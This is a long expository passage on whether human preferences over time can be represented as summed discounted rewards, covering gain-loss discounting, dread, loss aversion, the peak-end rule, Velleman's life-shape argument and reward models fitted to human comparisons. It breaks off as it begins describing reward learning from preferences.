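Suppose someone's reward is proportional to money, and their discount factor per period is 0.8 for gains and 0.95 for losses. An engineer who uses γ = 0.8 for both can still match all of this person's choices between single outcomes. The engineer keeps the reward for gains proportional to money and makes the penalty for losing x dollars proportional to x^a, where a = ln 0.8 / ln 0.95 ≈ 4.35. The table shows how bad various losses are, as a percentage of how bad it is to lose $10 now.

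| Loss | Person | Model with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 now | 100% | 100% |
| $9.50 now | 95% | 80% |
| $10 next period | 95% | 80% |
| $5 now and $5 next period | 97.5% | 9% |
| $8.70 now and $8.70 next period | 170% | 98% |

The model ranks the single losses correctly, including the tie between losing $9.50 now and $10 next period. It is badly wrong about sequences with two losses, because half the loss is only about one-twentieth as bad in the model. A program that used it would choose to lose $8.70 twice rather than $10 once.

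The engineer also can't tell from single outcomes how much a loss matters compared with a gain. Any gain is better than any loss, so the engineer can multiply the whole loss function by any positive number without changing any choice between single outcomes. Suppose the engineer picks the multiplier that makes losing $10 cancel winning $10, as it does for this person. The program would then give up $5 now for 62 cents next period, but would refuse to give up $20 now for $250 next period. The person would want at least $6.25 in the first case and at least $25 in the second.

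This freedom disappears when people choose between whole sequences, as in Koopmans's theorem. No single γ fits the person in the example, because delaying an outcome by one period multiplies its value by 0.8 if it is a gain and by 0.95 if it is a loss.

Manzini and Mariotti argue that some well-known anomalies don't contradict the axioms for single dated outcomes, and only require the utility function to have a particular shape. The lower discount rates for fines, on their own, can be explained this way. To show that people discount losses less, researchers also have to measure the utility of money. Abdellaoui, Attema and Bleichrodt measured it in 2010 using choices over time. According to *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013), they found that each extra euro gained added less utility than the one before, while the utility of losses was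 close to proportional to the amount lost. The discount functions for gains and losses still differed after they corrected for this.

### Two constant rates don't make a constant rate

If gains and losses have separate discount factors, the total is still a sum with one term for each period, so preferences remain separable. However, they are no longer stationary, even if both discount factors are constant.

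Suppose the same person can borrow $10 now and repay $10 next period. The loan is worth 10 − 9.5 = 0.5, so they accept it. If the loan starts one period later, it is worth 8 − 9.03 = −1.03, so they refuse. But when the later date arrives, they will want the loan. With a single γ, delaying the loan by one period would multiply its value by γ, so the value couldn't change from positive to negative.

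When gains and losses have separate discount factors, a person's preference can also depend on what counts as one outcome. Suppose this person will win $10 and lose $9 on the same day next period. If they treat the day as a net gain of $1, it is worth 0.8 and they want it. If they discount the two amounts separately, it is worth 8 − 8.55 = −0.55 and they don't. A discounted sum with a single discount factor and rewards proportional to money gives the same answer either way.

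### Getting bad things over with

People prefer some losses to come sooner rather than later. Loewenstein and Prelec cite two experiments from the 1960s in which people preferred immediate electric shocks to delayed ones. In a 1987 study, Carson, Horowitz and Machina asked nonsmokers how much money they would need right away to agree to smoke a pack of cigarettes, either immediately or in 1, 5 or 10 years. The amount rose with the delay, whereas ordinary discounting predicts that it would fall.

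Loewenstein and Prelec attribute this to dread, since waiting for something unpleasant can itself be unpleasant. It conflicts with a single γ in a way that the sign effect doesn't. Write o for an ordinary day. Wanting a good dinner today rather than tomorrow requires

r(dinner) + γ r(o) > r(o) + γ r(dinner)

and, since the dinner is better than an ordinary day, γ must be below 1. Wanting to get a shock today rather than tomorrow requires

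r(shock) + γ r(o) > r(o) + γ r(shock)

and, since the shock is worse than an ordinary day, γ must be above 1. Someone who wants both to come today can't have a single γ, whatever the rewards. Changing the shape of the discount curve doesn't help either, because today would need both more and less weight than tomorrow.

Benoît and Ok's formula does not solve this problem. If a loss becomes 5 percent worse with each period of delay, matching it with γ = 0.8 requires an exponent of ln 0.8 / ln 1.05, or about −4.6. A negative exponent would make large losses less bad than small ones.

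A sum can still represent dread if losses have their own weights. Loewenstein and Prelec account for anticipation by multiplying an outcome's utility by the number of periods before it. If each day of waiting adds 10 percent to the badness of a shock, the weights for shocks are 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on. With these weights for shocks and falling weights for gains, the sum represents someone who wants both the dinner and the shock today.

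But dread may also make earlier outcomes worse. If the thought of Friday's operation spoils Thursday's dinner, the value of the dinner depends on a later outcome, which violates separability. To account for this, the state would have to include what the person expects to happen; adding past outcomes wouldn't be enough.

### Loss aversion within a period

People are often more sensitive to a loss than to a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. A discounted sum can represent this if, for example, the reward is x for a gain of x dollars and −2x for a loss of x dollars. Each reward still depends only on that period's outcome.

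Abdellaoui and colleagues measured loss aversion over time in two experiments, one with 68 students in Rotterdam and one in Paris. They first found the single immediate payment that each student considered as good as a pair of payments, one immediate and one at a fixed later date. Because they varied the amounts but not the delay, they could measure the utility of money while estimating only one time weight. They did the same for losses. They then paired a later gain with an immediate loss and looked for the size of loss that made the pair as good as gaining and losing nothing.

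Suppose utility is proportional to money within gains and within losses, and a gain in a year has 0.9 times the weight of the same gain now. If a student is indifferent between nothing and losing €45 now to gain €100 in a year, a euro lost counts as much as 0.9 × 100 / 45 = 2 euros gained. The earlier questions about gains are needed because this answer alone would also fit a student who isn't loss averse but has a discount factor of 0.45.

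Reversing the order would also distinguish these two explanations. If losses count double and a loss in a year is multiplied by a discount factor of 0.95, gaining €100 now makes up for losing about €53 in a year. If there is no loss aversion and the discount factor is 0.45, it makes up for losing about €222.

Most students were loss averse when choosing between outcomes at different times, but they were more loss averse when choosing between gambles. A student's loss aversion in one setting didn't predict their loss aversion in the other. This is a problem for an expected discounted sum, which uses the same reward function for both. Engineers can't safely use loss aversion measured with gambles to rank sequences of outcomes.

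The choices in Rotterdam were hypothetical, and the method assumes preferences are separable across periods. If looking forward to a gain makes an immediate loss easier to bear, the method will measure this as weaker loss aversion. The experiments therefore measure loss aversion in mixed sequences without testing whether people add up the gains and losses.

### Losing first and winning last

In 1991, Ross and Simonson asked people to choose between hypothetical sequences of gains and losses, such as winning $85 and then losing $15, or losing $15 and then winning $85. Loewenstein and Prelec report that participants overwhelmingly preferred the sequences that ended with a gain.

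Ordinary loss aversion can't explain a preference for losing first, because both orders contain the same gain and the same loss. If the loss counts double, the undiscounted total is 85 − 30 = 55 either way. With a discount factor of 0.99, winning first is slightly better, at 55.3 against 54.2. But if dread makes the loss 5 percent worse when it comes later, winning first is worth only 85 − 31.5 = 53.5, which is less than the 54.2 for losing first. A model that adds up the values of the outcomes can therefore explain the preference if it includes dread.

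The same explanation doesn't work for the choices about visiting the aunt, which also mix a bad event with a good one. Suppose the aunt is worth −A and the friends are worth F, and that bad and good weekends have separate weights, b_t and g_t. Seeing the aunt on weekend s and the friends on a later weekend t is better than the reverse if

A b_t + F g_t > A b_s + F g_s.

The choice therefore still depends on a single number for each weekend, A b + F g, which has to be higher for the later weekend. Like a single set of weights, this number can't rise every week and still be lower at the end of the half-year than at the start.

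Loewenstein and Prelec suggest another reason people prefer to end with a gain. People get used to what they have, so each outcome sets the reference point for the next. Suppose each outcome is worth its amount in dollars minus half of any drop from the previous outcome, and the first outcome is compared with 0. Winning $85 and then losing $15 includes a drop of 100, so the sequence is worth 70 − 50 = 20. Losing $15 first includes a drop of only 15, so that sequence is worth 70 − 7.5 = 62.5.

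Moving reference points violate separability. With the same rule, a person choosing between two sequences over three days would have the following preferences:

| Outcome on day three | $6 then $0 | $0 then $5 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | $6 then $0 |
| $5 | 11 − 3 = 8 | 10 − 0 = 10 | $0 then $5 |

Both sequences have the same outcome on day three, but that outcome changes which sequence is better. After $5 on day two, getting nothing on day three would be a drop, while getting another $5 would not.

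A Markov reward can represent this rule if the state includes the previous day's outcome. This is harder if the reference point adjusts slowly, because the state then needs more than one past outcome, or if it depends on expectations, because the state then needs information about the future.

A dislike of drops doesn't explain why people spread out treats. In the three-weekend version of the lobster experiment, the only sequence that never gets worse is eating at home, then having French, then lobster. Someone who dislikes drops should therefore be more willing to delay the French dinner when the lobster follows, but the students were less willing.

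It is also unclear whether people foresee how they will adapt or simply dislike seeing the numbers go down. Loewenstein and Prelec consider both possible. If people foresee adapting, the reference point changes how much they expect to enjoy each outcome. If they simply dislike declines, it affects how they compare the sequences even when they would enjoy the outcomes just as much in either order.

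### One bad day or two

Experiments with two losses also challenge a common assumption about reference points. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choices between gambles, each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. If losing x dollars causes √x units of pain, losing $50 twice on one day causes 10 units, while losing $50 on each of two days causes about 14.1. People should therefore prefer to have both losses on the same day.

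Thaler and Johnson (1990) found the opposite when they asked people to imagine how they would feel. People expected to be less unhappy if two losses came at different times. They also expected to be happier if two gains, such as winning $25 in one lottery and $50 in another, came at different times.

A sum can represent both answers if each extra dollar lost hurts more than the one before. If losing x dollars has a reward of −x²/100, losing $100 in one day has a reward of −100, but losing $50 on each of two days has a total reward of only −50. Abdellaoui and colleagues found utility of this shape for losses over time, although for losses in gambles they found utility that was proportional to the loss or had the opposite shape. Thaler and Johnson's result is therefore a problem for using prospect theory's reward function over time, but not necessarily for adding rewards.

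Thaler and Johnson suggested that one loss makes people more sensitive to the next. Linville and Fischer (1991) proposed instead that people have a limited capacity to cope with losses and need time to restore it. They found that people were more inclined to combine small losses than large ones. Under either explanation, preferences violate separability if the effect of the first loss lasts into the next period.

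Researchers could test whether a simple sum explains how people want losses spaced by varying the gap between two losses. If people only want to avoid a large loss in one day, then, ignoring discounting, two losses a day apart should be about as bad as two losses a month apart. If they need time to recover, the longer gap should be better. Loewenstein and Prelec point out that the experiments compared two outcomes together with the same outcomes apart, but didn't measure how far apart people wanted them.

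### When adding money makes an option less attractive

Scholten and Read found a more basic conflict with summation in *Better is worse, worse is better* (2014). They offered people a choice between £75 today and £100 in a year. More people chose the £100 when the £75 option also included £5 in a year. More people also chose the £100 when getting it required paying £5 today. If people summed discounted rewards, both changes should have shifted choices toward the £75, because the first adds a gain to that option and the second adds a loss to the other.

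If someone switches from £75 to £100 when the £75 is followed by £5, a sum can represent both choices only if receiving £5 is worse than receiving nothing. Scholten and Read explained the changes in choice by a preference for improvement. Receiving £75 and then £5 is a decline, while paying £5 and then receiving £100 is an improvement. They found similar changes when the main amounts were payments instead of receipts.

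The Zhejiang experiments tested this explanation by adding amounts that should have the opposite effect. Each row in the table compares two separate groups of about 100 students.

| Option | Added to it | Share choosing it without the addition | Share choosing it with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive 200 yuan in week 26 | Receive 5 in week 25 | 82% | 48.5% |
| Receive 300 yuan in week 52 | Pay 5 in week 53 | 18% | 30% |
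| Pay 200 yuan in week 26 | Pay 5 in week 25 | 56% | 71% |
| Pay 300 yuan in week 52 | Receive 5 in week 53 | 44% | 32% |

Receiving 5 yuan and then 200 is an improving sequence and pays more in total, but far fewer students chose it. The last change was not statistically significant, but all four changes were in the opposite direction from what a preference for improvement or a preference for more money would predict.

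A possible explanation is that mentioning another amount draws attention to the money and away from the delay. Students who focus on the money will choose to receive 300 yuan rather than 200, and to pay 200 rather than 300. This explanation fits all four rows, but the experiments didn't measure attention directly.

Sun and Jiang (2015) found a similar effect when a gain came before a loss. People chose between gaining 220 yuan in three weeks and 270 yuan in five weeks. When each option also included a loss in six weeks, 21 yuan for the first and 27 yuan for the second, more people chose the second. The larger loss should have made the second option relatively less attractive, and that option also declined more steeply. Each option had only one gain and one loss, so this result can't show whether people want to isolate a single loss among several gains, as Loewenstein and Prelec suspected.

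The tradeoff model offers another explanation for Scholten and Read's original result. *Tradeoffs Between Sequences* (Read and Scholten, 2012) proposes a version in which larger payments count for more in the average delay, but not in full proportion to their size. With a setting close to the best fit for their data, £75 today and £5 in a year have an average delay of 3.2 months.

If someone needs exactly £25 more to make up for a 12-month wait, £75 today is as good to them as £100 in a year. After the £5 is added, waiting for the £100 brings only £20 more, but the extra wait is only 8.8 months. £18.40 is enough to make up for that, so this person now chooses the £100. But a shorter average delay can't explain the first row of the table in the same way, because the extra 5 yuan arrives before the 200 yuan and so slightly shortens the average delay of the option that became less popular.

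In another of Read and Scholten's tests of shared payments, 20 percent of 132 Americans preferred $400 in 50 weeks to $300 today. When both options also included $350 in four weeks, the share rose to 27 percent. Read and Scholten chose $350 because it is halfway between the other two amounts, so a preference for improvement or spreading would not favour either option.

Extra money can make people more or less patient, depending on when they receive it. In an experiment with 277 Portuguese residents, adding €500 today to both options made people less willing to wait two months for €30 instead of taking €10 now. Adding the €500 to each payment instead, so that the choice was between €510 now and €530 in two months, made them more willing to wait. People were also more willing to wait for the €30 when the options stated that they would get €0 today if they waited and €0 in two months if they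 didn't. This is a framing effect, like the one produced by mentioning the dinner at home.

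## Are departures from summing mistakes, or part of what people value?

When someone's preferences don't fit a discounted sum, the person may have made a mistake, or the sum may leave out something they care about. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether a machine should use the formula, because a machine serves people badly if it copies their mistakes or overrides what they value.

### More pain with a better ending

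The best evidence that a departure from summing can be a mistake comes from a cold-water experiment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to go through two painful trials. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the researchers secretly warmed the water to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first. Asked afterward which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

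The long trial contains all the pain of the short trial plus 30 seconds more. A sum of rewards can represent a preference for the long trial only if 30 seconds in cold water gets a higher reward than 30 seconds with a dry hand. Setting γ above 1 or using any other positive weights doesn't help, because the extra pain still lowers the total.

The students also turned a dial during the trials to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds of the long trial, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4. Seventeen of these students chose the long trial, compared with only five of the 11 who felt little or no relief.

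Kahneman and his co-authors explain the pattern by the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moment. For the 21 students who felt relief, if discomfort peaked at 8.5, the short trial scores 8.5 and the long trial scores (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45. If discomfort stayed at 8.5 for the first minute and then fell steadily to 4.4, the sum over all seconds would be 510 for the short trial and about 704 for the long one. The long trial is therefore about a quarter less bad by the peak-end rule but 38 percent worse by the sum.

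The rule implies duration neglect, meaning that an episode's length has little effect on how people judge it afterwards. In another study, patients reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on the patients' later judgements. Pain at the worst and final moments predicted those judgements well.

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake because no student mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. One student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Most students said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall.

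*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes unpublished experiments that provide stronger evidence. People almost always chose the short trial when they saw descriptions of a long and a short one together, but most followed the peak-end rule when they judged a series of such descriptions one at a time. People therefore seem to accept that extra pain makes an episode worse, but fail to apply this when they compare two memories.

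### When people do pay attention to duration

Someone who chooses the long trial may still care about duration. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, imagine a person who judges pain by its total plus its final change. Pain levels of 2, 5 and 8 then score 15 + 3 = 18. Adding a final period at level 4 gives 19 − 4 = 15, so this person judges the longer episode less bad even though the added pain counts toward the total.

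Ariely and Loewenstein ran four experiments in which people judged 27 annoying sounds lasting 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. The table shows, on a common scale, how strongly the judgements depended on the loudest moment, the final moment and the duration.

| Type of judgement | Peak | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each sound on its own | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Payment wanted for hearing the sound again | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
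| Rating each sound against a standard sound | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Choosing between each sound and the standard | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Duration mattered more than twice as much when people compared sounds or put a price on them as when they rated them. But in all four experiments, people preferred sounds that became less annoying towards the end. The preference for a good ending was therefore more robust than the neglect of duration.

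Leaving duration out of a rating can also be sensible. If a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, the most useful answer describes a typical day there. If you called the trip wonderful because you had two weeks of slightly better than average days, you would mislead someone who plans to stay for an afternoon. A person can remember the average quality of an experience and consider its length when making a decision.

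Other experiments found that attention to duration varies. Schreiber and Kahneman played people an unpleasant sound for ten seconds, and the same sound followed by four quieter but still unpleasant seconds. People again tended to choose the longer version. But they rated longer sounds as worse in general. The effect of extra time didn't depend on how loud the sound was, whereas in a sum, extra time would matter more for louder sounds. Rinot and Zakay found that people's judgements of annoying sounds depended more on duration if they also had to estimate how long each sound lasted.

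The peak-end experiments that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin review used short episodes in which people were passive, and none of the episodes mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. The experiments are good evidence that memory can mislead people about a minute of pain, but much weaker evidence about how people judge a career, or a year with both good and bad months.

A better memory might also be worth some pain. With the figures above, the extra 30 seconds of cold water add about 194 points to the total. If the long trial left a memory that was one point less unpleasant for a little over three minutes, summing would also favor the long trial, as long as the sum included the time spent remembering. Ariely and Loewenstein make a similar point about patients who dread their next colonoscopy less because the last one ended gently. Kahneman and colleagues reply that their students trusted the memory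 they had, rather than choosing to suffer for the sake of a better one.

### The argument for adding up experience

Calling the students' choice a mistake requires a standard for how good or bad a whole episode is. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin propose adding up instant utility, which is how good or bad each moment feels at the time. They derive the sum from three conditions:

- Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad doesn't change the value of an episode.
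- Making any moment feel better never makes the episode worse.
- Replacing part of an episode with a better part always makes the whole episode better.

The third condition implies separability. If we divide an episode into three or more equal parts, its value is then a sum with one function for each part, much as in Debreu's theorem. The first condition makes these functions identical. A pleasant minute followed by nine neutral minutes is worth the same as nine neutral minutes followed by a pleasant one, because each is worth the same as the pleasant minute alone. The value of the episode is therefore

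V = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v converts it to a scale on which amounts can be added, with v(0) = 0. If the measurements of instant utility are already on such a scale, v isn't needed.

The conditions rule out discounting and preferences about order. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin accept this because they are asking how good an experience is, and that shouldn't depend on when it is evaluated. They also think that discounting biases people towards actions with immediate benefits and later harms. Their argument therefore supports summing rewards only when γ = 1, not when a designer sets γ = 0.9 because people are impatient.

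The formula also implies that an episode with one hour of pleasure and nine hours of pain is good overall only if the pleasure is, on average, more than nine times as good as the pain is bad. Someone who neglects duration could easily remember such an episode as good when it wasn't.

However, the argument applies only to feelings. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin agree that separability is unreasonable for events. Whether a strenuous walk or a book is better for the afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. They therefore require instant utility to include all such effects, so the walk has a lower instant utility after tennis. A reward function that assigns one number to "walk" can't represent this difference. A designer who relies on their argument has to measure people's feelings at each moment, or predict those feelings from everything that affects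 them, including the past and what people expect.

Even feelings can be summed only under certain conditions. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) points out that the measure of instant utility must capture everything relevant about each moment, and that an episode must be independent of any others it might be combined with. Episodes that meet both conditions may be hard to find. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical objections to separability and to the claim that timing doesn't matter.

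### Two lives with the same sum

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher J. David Velleman gave the best-known argument against adding up a person's well-being. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins happily and ends in misery. Most people think the first life is better, even if both contain the same total momentary well-being.

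This example alone doesn't rule out summing, since a sum with larger weights on later periods also favours the improving life. The preference could also have the same cause as the choice in the cold-water experiment. If the four quarters of the improving life are worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 and those of the declining life are worth 8, 6, 4 and 2, the peak-end rule gives the improving life (8 + 8)/2 = 8 and the declining one (8 + 2)/2 = 5.

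Another of Velleman's examples avoids both problems. Suppose two people each have ten years of a troubled marriage followed by years of happiness, and each year is exactly as good at the time in one life as in the other. The first person gets divorced and finds happiness with someone else. The second stays, and the marriage becomes happy because of what the couple learned from their troubles. Velleman thinks the second life is better because its bad years became the foundation of the later happiness instead of being wasted.

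The two lives have the same yearly values in the same order, so every weighted sum of those values ranks them equally, as do the peak-end rule and Loewenstein and Prelec's formula for improvement and spreading. If Velleman is right, even a perfect record of how good each moment was wouldn't be enough to work out the value of a life, because an event's contribution depends partly on its place in the person's story. Later events can change that place without changing what the event was like at the time.

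A defender of summing can reply that it is hard to imagine the two lives as having equal totals. The person who remarried probably has more regrets, and the person who stayed may be proud of having done so. If we can't help imagining these feelings, we may be judging two lives with different totals. This is a reasonable doubt about the example, but it doesn't refute it. Someone could still want their efforts to lead to something, whether or not they would feel worse if the efforts were wasted, and a sum of feelings leaves out that wish.

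### Putting the shape into the moments

The defender can also accept Velleman's judgement and keep the sum by describing each moment more fully. The designer could give a reward of 7 to a year that is "happy after a fresh start" and 8 to one that is "happy after working through troubles", instead of giving 7 to every happy year.

One drawback is that the state has to include more of the past, as it did for the diner who dislikes repetition. Adding last night's dinner was enough for the diner, but here the state has to record why a marriage is happy.

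Discounting creates another difficulty, because the total depends on which year the extra value is assigned to. Suppose redeeming the bad years is worth 10 points. At γ = 0.9, these points add 10 to the total if assigned to the present year, but only about 3.5 if assigned to a year a decade away. With γ = 1, they would add 10 in either case. It isn't clear which years should get the points, since the redemption could make the happy years better or the earlier, troubled years less bad.

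Redescribing outcomes can also stop the theory from ruling out any preferences. The philosopher John Broome illustrates this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains because climbing frightens him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because refusing to climb would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, unless staying at home when he could have gone climbing is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. If any difference between situations can count as a difference between outcomes, nobody ever violates transitivity.

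Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason to care which option Maurice turned down, the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. If it isn't, he has to be indifferent between them, and his preferences are irrational.

We can apply the same test to sequences. A designer may treat happiness after a fresh start and happiness after reconciliation as different states if it is reasonable to care about the difference. But the designer has to decide whether it is reasonable, and so whether Velleman is right, before choosing which states to use in the sum. The existence of a suitable sum therefore can't settle that question.

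Broome himself rejects separability across times in *Weighing Lives* (2004), partly because it ignores how long people live. Suppose either one person lives through two periods, or a second, equally well-off person replaces them after the first. Each period taken alone is the same in both cases, so adding up the periods' values can't show whether one long life is better than two short ones. This objection concerns populations and doesn't apply to a sequence within one person's life, so it doesn't settle whether the shape of that life matters.

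### Do rational goals have to be summable?

Bowling and colleagues anticipate the objection that people don't behave as their axioms require. They answer that expressing a goal differs from the behaviour people show in pursuing it, and that their theorem presumes that "all goals and purposes can be rationally expressed".

It makes sense to call the choice in the cold-water experiment a mistake. The students presumably wanted less pain, and their choice was a poor way of getting it, so a reward function that represents their goal doesn't have to reproduce their choice. It is also reasonable to call many violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms mistakes when people regret them once they notice them.

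However, this doesn't answer Velleman. A person who wants their early struggles to lead to something is pursuing a goal, and they may have thought about it carefully. Bowling and colleagues could exclude this goal only by calling it irrational, so their reply depends on whether rationality requires temporal γ-indifference, the axiom they add to the usual four.

There is a well-known argument that rationality requires transitivity. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what they have for something they prefer. If they start with A, they will pay to swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. They end up with what they started with and $3 less.

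The diner who dislikes repetition violates temporal γ-indifference, but nobody can exploit them in this way. Every exchange they would pay for gets them a pair of dinners they value more, so no series of exchanges can bring them back to where they started. They also stick to their plans. If they plan to have Thai food after an Italian dinner, they will still want it on the second evening.

Hyperbolic discounters who keep measuring delays from the present are easier to exploit. The person in the earlier example might pay in advance to exchange a reward of 60 for a later reward of 100, then pay to change back once the 60 was available. A constant discount rate is therefore more plausibly a requirement of rationality than separability is, at least for people who measure delays this way.

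Memorylessness is plausible if the description of the present includes everything about the past that matters, but the axiom doesn't specify what to include. A defender of the axiom might argue that rational people ignore the past, since they can't change it. Someone who keeps watching a bad film because they paid for the ticket seems to be making a mistake, and memorylessness would rule this out. But the past can also affect what a future choice achieves, as when someone ends a marriage after ten difficult years rather than after a week.

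Even with a complete description, temporal γ-indifference requires more than memorylessness. Bowling and colleagues don't allow γ(t) to exceed 1, so no step can make later differences matter more. Suppose an athlete cares 1.5 times as much about winning a race if they have spent a year training for it. If their preferences also satisfy the four usual axioms and memorylessness, those preferences fit the general formula with a multiplier of 1.5 for the training year, but violate temporal γ-indifference. Such preferences don't seem irrational.

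Ariely and Loewenstein note that many people accept transitivity once they understand it, and want to change choices that violate it. The same isn't true of adding up utility over time. This difference counts against treating the two principles as equally basic, though it doesn't prove that people are right to depart from summing.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility, and that people may be unable to rank options that serve very different values. They also object that a single reward that depends only on the current state can't easily express goals that extend over time, and that preferences leave out the values and reasons behind them.

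The same choice can be a mistake or an expression of someone's values, depending on the reason for it. One patient may choose a longer procedure with a gentler ending because they misremember how much it hurt, and another because they want to dread the next one less. A record of their choices wouldn't distinguish them. But the reasons people give aren't always reliable. When the students in the cold-water experiment compared the trials after choosing, they tended to say that the long one had been less cold at its coldest moment, although both had reached the same lowest temperature.

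### When the calculation is too hard

Some unusual discounting may come from difficulty with arithmetic. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by comparing choices about delayed money with choices that required a similar calculation but involved no delay. In the delayed task, people might value $50 in 12 months. In the other task, they valued $50 that would shrink 12 times by 4 percent and then be paid immediately. The correct answer to the second task is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.64, however patient the person is.

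People still produced a hyperbolic pattern, undervaluing payments that shrank only a few times and overvaluing those that shrank many times. When 500 people valued both shrinking and delayed payments, their answers on the two tasks were correlated at 0.34, so those who made this mistake also tended to discount delayed payments hyperbolically.

Two other results support this explanation. People who were confident they had made the best choice for themselves discounted at a nearly constant rate. When the researchers described amounts or delays with complicated expressions, people's choices became more hyperbolic. Much of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting of money may therefore show that people find discounting difficult, not that they want to discount this way.

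Designers who replace a constant γ with a hyperbolic curve because it fits people's choices better may therefore be copying an error. But a correlation of 0.34 leaves room for other causes. Enke and colleagues also found that complexity didn't distort one measure of whether people favour immediate payments, which works by delaying both payments in a choice by the same amount. And these experiments tested only single payments, so they don't show that preferences about the order of events are mistakes too.

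A similar design could test those preferences. Researchers could show people two lists of amounts, such as $2, $5, $8 and $8, $5, $2, and tell them they would receive the total today. Anyone who valued the rising list more would be making an arithmetic mistake. If the people who made this mistake were also the ones who preferred improving sequences of real events, that would suggest that some of that preference is a mistake too. If people valued both lists equally but still wanted the better dinner last, difficulty with adding wouldn't explain the preference.

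### Reflection, explanation and a change of frame

One way to tell mistakes from values is to put the options side by side and let people reconsider. The preference for extra pain mostly disappears when people see both episodes together. But in 2002, Shane Frederick and Daniel Read found that people's tendency to discount small amounts more steeply than large ones grew when they judged $10 and $1,000 in quick succession. The difference between discount rates for gains and losses also grew slightly. If people thought these differences were errors, they should have reduced them when they had the chance.

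A stricter test of whether a preference is a mistake is whether people keep it after hearing the argument against it. In *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) found that most people preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 to one that fell by the same steps. They also explained the case for the falling salary to see whether people would change their minds. By investing the extra early pay at 5 percent interest, people could spend as much each year as they would with the rising salary and have about $1,080 left at the end. The explanation made little difference, and most people still preferred the rising salary.

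This suggests that the preference isn't just a failure to notice the interest, but it doesn't show that people value improvement for its own sake. They may doubt that they would save the money, or feel that a falling salary reflects badly on them. In either case, a reward function for income alone would be wrong, but the remedy would be to include self-control or status, which may not require giving up summing. If engineers explain the interest in a way that trains people to answer as a model assumes, people's agreement is poor evidence that they endorse the model.

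Changing the frame of a question tests whether a preference depends on the wording. The preference for improvement does poorly on this test. Frederick and Loewenstein asked people to spread various events, including the free massages, over several years. Across all the events, about half the answers were roughly even, and the rest were split equally between improving and declining sequences.

The same people often treated good and bad events differently. When asked to spread 30 severe headaches over eight years, they put an average of 6.4 in the first year, 5.8 in the last and about three in each year between. Wanting massages early was almost uncorrelated with wanting headaches early (0.03 and 0.05 in two groups). This is hard to explain by a single attitude to time, but easier to explain if people want to get some pain over with, put some of it off and avoid too much in any one year.

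A preference that fails this test isn't always a mistake. Asking people to divide events between years may remind them of fairness between their present and future selves, while asking them to choose between sequences draws their attention to improvement. They could value both. But if a person's answer changes with the question, a designer can't treat either answer alone as their settled preference.

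Reflection can also give conflicting answers, as Kahneman and colleagues point out in discussing medical consent. In a later trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the procedure was finished for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and it improved patients' judgements of the whole procedure. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but their results suggest that patients who had experienced both the shorter and longer procedures would usually choose to repeat the longer one. Patients asked beforehand understand that they would be accepting more pain, and those asked afterwards know what both procedures were like. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the question of which preference should count has a straightforward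 answer.

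## What does a summed reward model learn from people who do not sum?

An engineer who fits a summed reward model to people's choices always gets a reward function, even if none can represent those choices. When people don't sum rewards, the fitted rewards are the ones that match their choices most closely on average, and these can be badly wrong about what people want.

### Fitting rewards to choices

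In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure that most researchers still follow. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on goals that people can recognise but find hard to specify, such as a backflip. A person watches two video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and either picks the better one, judges them equally good, or reports being unable to compare them.

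The reward model assigns a reward to every step, and the program adds up the rewards within each segment. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the person prefers the first segment is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the totals. If the totals are equal, P is 50 percent. If the first is larger by 1, P is 73 percent, and if it is larger by 2, P is 88 percent. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

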